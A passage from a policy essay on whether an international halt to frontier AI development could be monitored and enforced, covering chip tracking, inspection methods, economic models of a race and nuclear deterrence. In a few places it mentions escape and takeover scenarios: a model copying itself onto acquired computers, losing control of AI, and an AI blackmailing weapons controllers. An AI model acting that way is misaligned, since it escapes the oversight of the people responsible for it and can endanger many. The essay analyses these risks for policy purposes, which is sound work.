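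To control inference, inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters. They would also have to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, or check that each chip ran only approved models. This might still be feasible for uses that need a lot of computation. A single copy of a model might be enough to help a terrorist design a pathogen, but replacing a laboratory's research staff would take many copies running constantly, probably in data centres that inspectors already monitor. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small sites could together match a large deployment without any one being big enough to detect, and that some existing networks split a single request between computers in different countries.

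A government that regretted training a dangerous model could delete it but could not prove that it had. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves earlier versions. Tamper-proof records would help, but the developer might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Once the model had been trained, the developer's rivals would want permanent surveillance, but they could never be sure that nobody had copied the weights before it began.

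A training limit is valuable in large part because a rival can check, at least in principle, that no large training run is taking place, but cannot check that a model file no longer exists.

Once a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, even surveillance of the developer achieves little. Barnett's worst case is a model that can acquire computers and copy itself without human help. RAND, an American research organisation, has looked at extreme remedies such as shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, since some data centres are shielded.

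### What inspectors can use

Technical progress also helps inspectors. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres, and The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia had similar software by December of that year. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory tracking, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Industry associations say the technology is untested and needs years of review.

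Congress may pass the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track advanced chips and report any they suspect have reached prohibited users. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader who had to agree approved adding the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but it is not yet law. That week, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

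These measures are for enforcing American export controls. A treaty would require more of them, because China would have to trust the results. Its cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Barnett also wants tracking that a chip's owner cannot switch off. China's own chips would need an equivalent.

Inspectors could instead visit the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares these visits with on-chip checks. On-chip checks need no access to the building and may reveal only a rough location, but they depend on tamper-resistant chips. Visits need little new technology but work only if states can prevent smuggling. Either way, someone has to locate the chips once and then keep track of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might be able to retrospectively confirm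 the locations and owners of many chips already in use.

Researchers have made more progress on telling what a known chip is doing. MIRI describes three new methods, including one that recognises training from a chip's power consumption and memory use, without reading any data. Another taps every cable into a facility and stores a coded fingerprint of the traffic elsewhere, so auditors can later check whether the owner's records are genuine.

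The third method is to re-run a sample of the declared work. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an auditor's results might not match the originals exactly. The auditor would have to accept small mismatches, and a cheat could hide information in them. Cankaya showed that most of the variation comes from how the operator has set up the hardware and software. An auditor who knows this setup can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on a different type of chip.

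None of this monitoring technology is ready for a treaty between rivals. Barnett says it has to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. If monitoring fails, states would have to switch the chips off instead, which would also stop the owners from using existing models.

Growth in computing power could make a pause in AI development harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing while the permitted level of AI stays fixed, so a country that cheats later can catch up sooner. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter it. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs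 more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that governments should develop cheaper monitoring tools before a pause starts. Limiting chip production would presumably help too, by slowing the growth in computing power.

Better tools cannot offset every change in Barnett's list, because most of these tools work on chips that inspectors have already found. Enforcement in declared data centres could therefore become easier while secret clusters and copied models become harder to deal with.

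### Would anyone see the point of no return?

Barnett warns that a point of no return could pass unnoticed because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a model could drive dangerous research by itself.

The last two claims are convincing. Barnett's own definition shows the difficulty, because it includes any model that can "substantially" help to build a dangerous one. Barnett treats existing models as safe to keep running, but as Tadepalli notes, AI companies already report that their models speed up research. Two governments could easily disagree about whether that help is already substantial.

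*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or chips below which a training run is too small for governments to police. Inspectors could estimate that number by testing how well they find clusters of different sizes. A regime would then fail roughly when the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell to that level.

Suppose the breakdown point is 10^24 FLOP and a dangerous model would need between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP with today's methods. With Barnett's range for efficiency gains, that requirement would fall to the breakdown point in 1.7 to 10.5 years. The starting figures are guesses, and a new training method could suddenly invalidate them. Governments can still track some of the relevant quantities, such as the number of missing chips, the size of the largest model trained over the internet, and the least compute anyone has used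 to match last year's best models. These measurements could show whether the deadline was approaching faster than governments had assumed, though not exactly when it would arrive.

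## How does automation raise the cost of restraint?

Even a limit that inspectors could enforce would fail if governments thought they would lose too much by complying. Automation can increase that loss because, as AI does more of a country's ordinary work, stopping means giving up more income and more of the services people rely on. Stopping also means giving up faster progress as AI does more AI research, since each better model helps to build the next. The timing argument depends mainly on research, but a government could become reluctant to stop for purely economic reasons long before AI could run a laboratory.

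### The income a country would forgo

Suppose two economies start at the same size. One keeps developing AI and grows 10% a year, while the other accepts a halt and grows 2%. After t years, the first is larger by a factor of

(1.10 / 1.02)^t

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that keeps developing AI grows 10% a year while the one that halts grows 2%. The first is 46% larger after five years and more than twice as large after ten. Over the first five years, the economy that halts forgoes about 1.4 times its annual output before the halt. These growth rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If better AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, the gap would be 5% after five years and 10% after ten, which a government worried about extinction might well accept.

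The example also slightly understates how fast the economy that stops would grow. Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, so they would keep finding uses for the models they already had, and growth might stay above its old rate for a while.

Switching off existing AI would reduce output sooner than forgoing better models. If existing models raise a country's output by 5%, switching them off would lose the whole 5% at once, plus any losses from disruption in firms that no longer had staff to do the work. Forgoing better models would barely reduce output at first. The shortfall would take five years to reach 5% if better AI added one percentage point to annual growth, but only about eight months in the 10% case.

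Under the MIRI draft, states would only have to forgo better models. But if monitoring failed and a country's operators had to switch off their chips, the country would also lose the work that existing models do on them. Better monitoring would therefore make restraint less damaging to states and easier to enforce.

Researchers at AI companies show how quickly people can come to depend on AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a survey that asked them what they would trade to keep their best coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are stated preferences from some of the world's heaviest users, so most workplaces would presumably give up less. But they suggest how more of the economy might react to losing AI after organising its work around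 it.

Customers are spending much more on AI than they used to. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd thinks AI is probably worth more to customers than they pay, since competition from open models keeps prices down. Customers would keep much of that value during a halt, because they could still use the models they already pay for.

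Investors would lose more from a halt. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $764 billion in 2026, which is more than 2% of American GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad. After a halt, data centres could still run existing models, but investors have also paid for the prospect of much better ones. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration that one chart of AI progress is holding up the global stock market. Anthropic has also recently sold shares to the public. A halt could therefore cost shareholders a great deal on the day a government announced it, years before anyone could see the effect on national income.

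### How much faster AI research has become

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the findings.

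METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

This already increases how much progress a pause gives up. If progress has doubled in speed, a one-year pause gives up what used to take two years. That figure is 16 months at the low end of METR's range and three years at the high end.

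Outsiders must take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. But experts have not consistently overestimated progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

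Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's models would not improve 12 times faster if experiments still took weeks to run. METR saw no sign that shortages of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

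### What AI still cannot do in research

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. It is less clear whether AI could replace them, and the answer depends a good deal on how evaluators test it.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

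METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human comparison is with a skilled person who is new to the project, and that the tasks are tidier than most real work, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in 27 hours. In November, models also did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

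AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents also fell short on open-ended work. The agents had to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper, and its authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts.

OpenAI's figures for its own research fall in between. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The gap is large.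 OpenAI's agents had roughly even odds of completing tasks of two to four hours, when METR's test tasks suggested they would have those odds on tasks of 27 hours. Still, their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will run a laboratory by itself in the next few months, but a weaker reason to think that developers will give up little by stopping before then. METR found a twofold acceleration at a company where people still direct the research, so what developers give up seems to grow gradually, well before AI does most of the work. Governments that watched only for full automation would notice the change late. Epoch AI has tried to list the work involved, dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current models automate each one, which might help governments follow the change.

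A faster pace alone doesn't guarantee runaway growth. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then helped no further, progress would continue at twice its old rate. The value of continuing development rises steeply only if each new model speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Nobody has observed this feedback for long enough to know how far it goes.

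### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

A faster pace need not give anyone a lasting lead if rivals catch up just as quickly. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built an economic model for RAND to determine when a temporary lead would become permanent. The paper focuses on artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do any work a person can. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until rivals cannot catch up. It does not require military superiority and would not automatically let the leader control anyone.

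Sytsma considers a leader and a follower, which could be countries or groups of countries. They differ in how good their AI technology is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better technology encourages wider deployment, which produces experience and data that improve the technology. Better technology and wider deployment both raise the leader's income, some of which pays for more hardware.

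Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap, on a logarithmic scale where zero means equality. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, the model reduces to

yearly change in x = a·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x + d·z

Here β is how much deployment improves technology, and ρ is how much technology increases deployment. The numbers a and d are how much the size of each gap affects its own growth. They are negative if rivals copy and catch up, but a is positive if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

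If a and d are both negative, the gaps widen when

β × ρ > a × d

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though rivals keep copying its technology. If a is positive, the gaps widen whatever β and ρ are, because Sytsma assumes that d is always negative.

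A hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can deploy, but it does not necessarily keep the follower from falling far behind. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres until it has far more of them than the follower.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. The table gives the range of results across the two speeds of investment.

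| Leader's head start | Follower catches up | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. Across all runs, the follower caught up in about 21%, and the leader reached a hundredfold income gap in about 51%. In the remaining 28%, the gap was technically self-reinforcing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which most governments would not call dominance.

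### How much the assumptions decide

The 51% figure for extreme dominance depends heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for a, so it is not a reliable estimate of how likely that outcome is. The runs drew a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and that range alone made AI progress self-reinforcing in about 62% of them. In those runs the follower could never catch up unaided. The leader reached a hundredfold gap in roughly 78% of them, but in only about 5% of the runs where a was negative. By Sytsma's count, 96% of the cases of extreme dominance involved self-reinforcing AI progress.

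The top of that range is hard to justify. Sytsma assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that only the leader has it, and that a quarter of the benefit survives imitation. METR measured about a twofold speedup, at a company whose main competitor has similar tools. The calculation also doesn't match the model. It estimates how much faster the leader's technology would improve each year, which would add a fixed amount to the gap, but in the model the parameter *a* multiplies the existing gap, so its effect grows as the leader pulls ahead.

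Other assumptions also favour dominance: AI can fully replace human labour, it works reliably wherever a country deploys it, nobody loses control of it, other countries don't ally against the leader, and the strength of each feedback stays constant for 20 years however large the gap becomes. Sytsma finds that dominance can still occur if AI replaces people only partly, and warns against treating any of the results as forecasts. The results are better evidence about which feedbacks matter than about how likely dominance is.

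The model also measures only the gap between two rivals, so it mainly describes what a country loses by stopping alone. If both stopped under a verified agreement, the leader would forgo future income but could keep much of its existing lead. A government that thought the winner would also gain military dominance would care even more about whether its rival had really stopped.

### What acting late achieves in the model

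Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the moment the leader became five times as rich as the follower. The follower then tried one of two responses. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's computing power, supply chains and new infrastructure. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 and, where it failed, how long it delayed the gap on average.

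| Response, starting at a fivefold gap | AI progress is self-reinforcing | AI progress is not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% (0.4 years) | 30.1% (2.6 years) |
| Medium denial | 6.2% (0.9 years) | 67.5% (4.9 years) |
| Strong denial | 11.5% (1.3 years) | 92.8% (6.9 years) |
| Weak containment | 0.3% (no delay) | 9.6% (0.4 years) |
| Medium containment | 0.6% (no delay) | 14.5% (0.8 years) |
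| Strong containment | 0.8% (0.1 years) | 19.3% (1.3 years) |

Sytsma also varied when denial began. When AI progress was self-reinforcing, strong denial that began early prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time, and this rate fell quickly as the starting gap grew. When progress was not self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, but weaker denial became less effective the later it began.

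This agrees with part of the timing argument. Mild measures have to come early, whereas harsh ones can sometimes afford to wait, provided that AI research isn't driving the lead. But even early, strong denial failed about three times out of four when AI research was driving it, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that prompt economic pressure would be enough. (The more encouraging column is based on only about 80 runs.)

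Denial does so badly partly because Sytsma gave it only a small effect on a, the parameter that mattered most. The strong version reduces a by 0.06, while the runs used values as high as 0.5. A cut that size would cancel only about 12% of the positive values in that range. A halt that stopped the leader's frontier research would have a far larger effect, but Sytsma did not test one. The simulation is therefore a reason to doubt export controls against a country that keeps racing, but much weaker evidence about a regime in which that country has agreed to stop.

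### What could make restraint cheaper

Letting countries keep using existing models would most directly reduce what they give up by halting development. This effect would grow over time, because a country that stopped in 2026 could keep much better models than one that stopped in 2024. That counts against the timing argument. A later halt would forgo faster progress, but it would also leave people with more benefits during the halt, and some governments might decide that those were enough.

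The better models would also be better at AI research. A regime that let everyone keep them would have to stop people from using them to develop their successors, possibly on clusters too small for inspectors to find. A late halt might therefore be harder to enforce, even though having these models would make it easier to accept.

Sharing the benefits of AI could help with countries that are being asked not to develop their own. In the growth example, after ten years, the economy growing 10% a year could raise the income of the one growing 2% to what 5% growth would have produced by transferring about 16% of its own income. That would be a very large transfer, but the donor would still be far richer than it was at the start.

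Trust is the harder problem, because a country that gave up its own AI programme in return for payments would have little means of enforcing them once the leader had pulled far ahead. Sharing the gains from better AI also does less to support a full halt, because there would be no such gains to share. The leading countries could still offer cheap access to existing models, which would cost them little and might matter a good deal to poorer countries that have barely begun to use AI. However, this would not compensate the leaders themselves for halting.

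Public anger over lost jobs might affect the leaders more than the prospect of growth. In Sytsma's model, national income keeps growing, but wages make up a shrinking share of it and the rest goes to whoever owns or deploys the AI. Voters who had lost their jobs would not feel that a halt deprived them of 10% growth. An elected government might therefore value continued AI development less than the national accounts suggest.

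But that anger could be hard to turn into a useful agreement. Someone who has lost a job to an existing model may want that model switched off, and a halt on training better ones would not bring the job back. Large job losses would also tend to come after businesses had reorganised around AI, when switching it off would cost the most. Governments could instead respond with taxes and welfare payments, funded by the growth that a halt would reduce. Anger in either the United States or China would also not make the other country stop.

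*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI had released a new model three days earlier. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, so even people who sincerely want restraint may keep going until a rule binds everyone. A common rule would remove this competitive disadvantage, but governments would still have to give up the progress itself.

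## Why would belief in a decisive advantage make states refuse to stop?

A government that wants AI for economic growth can weigh that growth against sanctions fairly directly, since both affect its income. A decisive strategic advantage is harder to weigh against sanctions, because it would outlast them and might let the winner end them.

Suppose sanctions would cost a holdout a fifth of its income each year until the race ends, and its leaders expect that to take five years. The total cost would be one year's income, an enormous loss for a country at peace. But suppose the leaders also think dominance would raise their country's income by 10% permanently. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that gain is worth about 3.3 years' income today, so they would keep racing if they saw more than a 30% chance of winning.

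Fear of losing makes states harder to deter. If a state thinks that stopping would let a rival win, and that subjection to the rival would cost it 10% of its income forever, a 15% chance of winning is enough to make it keep racing despite sanctions. If it also expects the race to end in two years instead of five, the sanctions have less time to do damage, and a 6% chance is enough. Doubling the sanctions would double both figures. But leaders who thought defeat would end their country's independence might accept any economic loss to avoid it, and then no sanctions would work.

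In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than how close the technology really is. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that even if no AI could deliver a decisive advantage, a state that expected a rival to gain one might take extreme measures to prevent it. Conversely, if a decisive advantage were possible but leaders didn't believe in it, they might agree to a halt quite readily.

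### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which each of two countries chooses once whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline pace or accelerate by taking less care. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from using the technology later. If either accelerates, both lose c because catastrophe becomes more likely. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x.

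The last column of the table shows what a country can expect if A is 100, B is 20, c is 10 and x is 25%.

| The country | Its rival | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the baseline | Keeps to the baseline | (A + B)/2 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Keeps to the baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 |
| Keeps to the baseline | Accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 |

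Whatever the rival does, the country does better by accelerating. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

In the example, the left side is 20 and the right side is 10. If c rose to 30, a lone racer would get only 50, so two countries that kept to the baseline would have no reason to change. But a mutual race would also be stable. A country facing a racer bears the danger anyway, so in this model it does better to race back, however large c is.

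Abraham and colleagues do not include sanctions, but a penalty that falls only on a country that accelerates is easy to add. In the original example, a penalty above 10 would stop a country from racing against a rival that held back, and a penalty above 20 would stop it even against a rival that raced. If leaders valued victory at 500 instead of 100, those thresholds would rise to 110 and 120, so a fivefold increase in the prize can require an elevenfold increase in the penalty.

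A second version of the model lets the countries choose again in each round. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until then both countries earn something from ordinary AI. They can agree to keep to the baseline and to punish any violation by racing for good. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and let k be the gain from racing alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B). Each round brings m to each country if both keep to the baseline, n to each if both race, and f to a country that races alone. The agreement holds if

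c + ((1 − h)/h) × (m − n) > h × k + (1 − h) × (f − n)

The left side is what a state loses by cheating, both from the added danger and from giving up the better income that would have continued without a race. The right side is what it gains from a one-round head start. If m is 5, n is 4, f is 6 and the other values are as in the original example, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 50%. If leaders value victory at 500, the agreement breaks down when that chance reaches about 13%.

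This is the closest these models come to formalising the timing argument. The threat to race in return deters cheating while AGI looks distant, but deters it much less once the next round may be the last, and a bigger prize makes that happen sooner. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI fixed. If it rose steadily and both countries could see the breakdown coming, the agreement might fail earlier, because neither would expect the other to honour it at the end.

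The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks, that each notices cheating after one round, and that somebody will certainly build AGI. Even its cooperative outcome is a slower race, so the model can't show whether the two countries would agree to stop.

### What could turn a race into a halt

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses until the technology is safe or races. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which the typical estimate for human extinction was around 5% but estimates for a wider range of disasters were higher.

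Four other quantities decide what the states do:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

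These produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and neither would gain by racing |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, but otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind it races |
| Preemption | Both race |

A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

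C > (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

where r is the 15% risk from racing and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause even while its rival races if

C > ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

The next table applies these formulas to two evenly matched states, for which q is one half.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause with a pausing rival | C needed to pause while the rival races |
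|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A halt therefore becomes easier to keep if leaders think the loser will share more of the benefits, are less sure that a lead will bring victory, or see racing as more dangerous. However, the last change also makes pausing alone much less attractive if, as Roussel and colleagues assume, a racer gains speed in proportion to the risk it takes, because a more reckless rival is then more likely to win.

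When the winner takes everything, a C of 1.59 means that the drop in value from defeat to losing control is 1.59 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Leaders who fear extinction far more than foreign rule will easily exceed that threshold. But C is zero for leaders who think subjection is as bad as extinction, and two states with such leaders would race even if both accepted the 15% risk.

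A capability gap between states can prevent a mutual pause. Suppose C is 2, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Two evenly matched states can then sustain a mutual pause. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both move at the same pace, the state behind would pause only if C were above 2.79, so it races, and the leader then races too. If the leader's chance is 88%, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, but the state behind still races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

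In this model, the state that is behind is harder to stop. That seems to contradict the common suspicion that China would welcome a treaty because it is behind, but the two views assume different things about what happens after the halt. Roussel and colleagues assume that somebody eventually builds superintelligence safely and that a pause leaves the leader ahead, so a laggard that pauses is probably accepting defeat. A permanent halt would deny the leader its victory, and the laggard would gain more from it. The United States might therefore prefer a pause with an end date and China one without, which would be awkward to negotiate.

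The model probably overstates the benefit of pausing in one respect, because it assumes that a pause removes the danger completely. If researchers still couldn't control superintelligence after several years of halted development, the pause would only have delayed the danger.

### Is the problem one of trust?

Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both cooperate and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and their argument requires the 2 to go to the racer. With those numbers, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman infer that even far-from-perfect inspections could be good enough.

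The RAND model shows how much that conclusion depends on the payoffs. In it, a country should hold back if its confidence that its rival will do the same is greater than k/c, the gain from racing alone divided by the harm the danger would cause. If k is 20 and c is 100, it needs to be only 20% sure. With the same k, it needs to be 67% sure if c is 30, and even complete trust is not enough if c is below 20. The ratio k/c therefore determines whether a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and this can change as its leaders revise their view of the gain or the danger.

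Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that motivates the race also implies a large danger, because an AI able to defeat a nuclear power would be an extraordinary threat if it escaped control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the risks of racing outweigh the benefits. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they add that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so it can't treat the rival's choice as fixed, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does. They also point out that controlling the first AGI would not end the danger, since someone could misuse it or lose control of a later system.

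But Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad, so they go ahead. They would hold back if an inspection system lowered their estimate for China to below 10%, so the problem is still a lack of trust.

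The example works because its leaders care only about survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume throughout. Leaders who also wanted to dominate others would see victory as a gain, so proof that China had stopped might encourage them to continue. Inspections can reduce a government's fear of losing but not its ambition, so its motive for racing matters at least as much as the size of the advantage it expects.

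### Could a lead in AI defeat nuclear weapons?

The argument for a decisive advantage relies on speed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that if AI research accelerates explosively, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. He expects that the leader could destroy a rival's armed forces with few casualties of its own, even if the rival has nuclear weapons. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that other analysts worry AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers.

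According to Katzke and Futerman, AI would give the leading state a decisive advantage only if its military power rose in a sudden leap and it could escape nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep pace.

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that AI could enable a state to disarm a nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at almost the same moment. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. On average two would survive, enough to destroy two cities. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation, so it would have little basis for trusting its estimate of success.

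Missile defence has a similar problem, because bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences and withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. A state could also protect its command systems by disconnecting them from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

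North Korea is his main evidence that wealth cannot overcome this. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by the United States. On this reasoning, even a country with a decisive economic advantage could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give way on something vital.

 

The countermeasures Fearon describes take time, and a government has to see the threat before it can start on them. If AI progress were as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a rival might not have the years needed to redesign its forces. Fearon replies that the attacker would be slow too, since new weapons need factories, training and thousands of small decisions by organisations. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. His argument gives strong reason to doubt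 that a lead of a few months would bring conquest, but weaker reason to doubt that a ten-year lead would.

Leads in AI may not last long. A rival can steal a finished model much faster than it can develop one, and Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Mueller suggests that China might even prefer to be a "fast follower", which would let the Americans do the expensive research, then steal the results and use them more effectively. The best Chinese models are already only months behind.

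The leader could respond by keeping its best models secret, which would prevent rivals from training on the models' outputs but wouldn't stop a spy from copying the weights. Faster research also makes a lead of a given length more valuable. Whether a lead becomes decisive therefore depends on how quickly the leader can turn better AI into military power compared with how quickly its rivals can copy the AI. No government could be confident of the result in advance.

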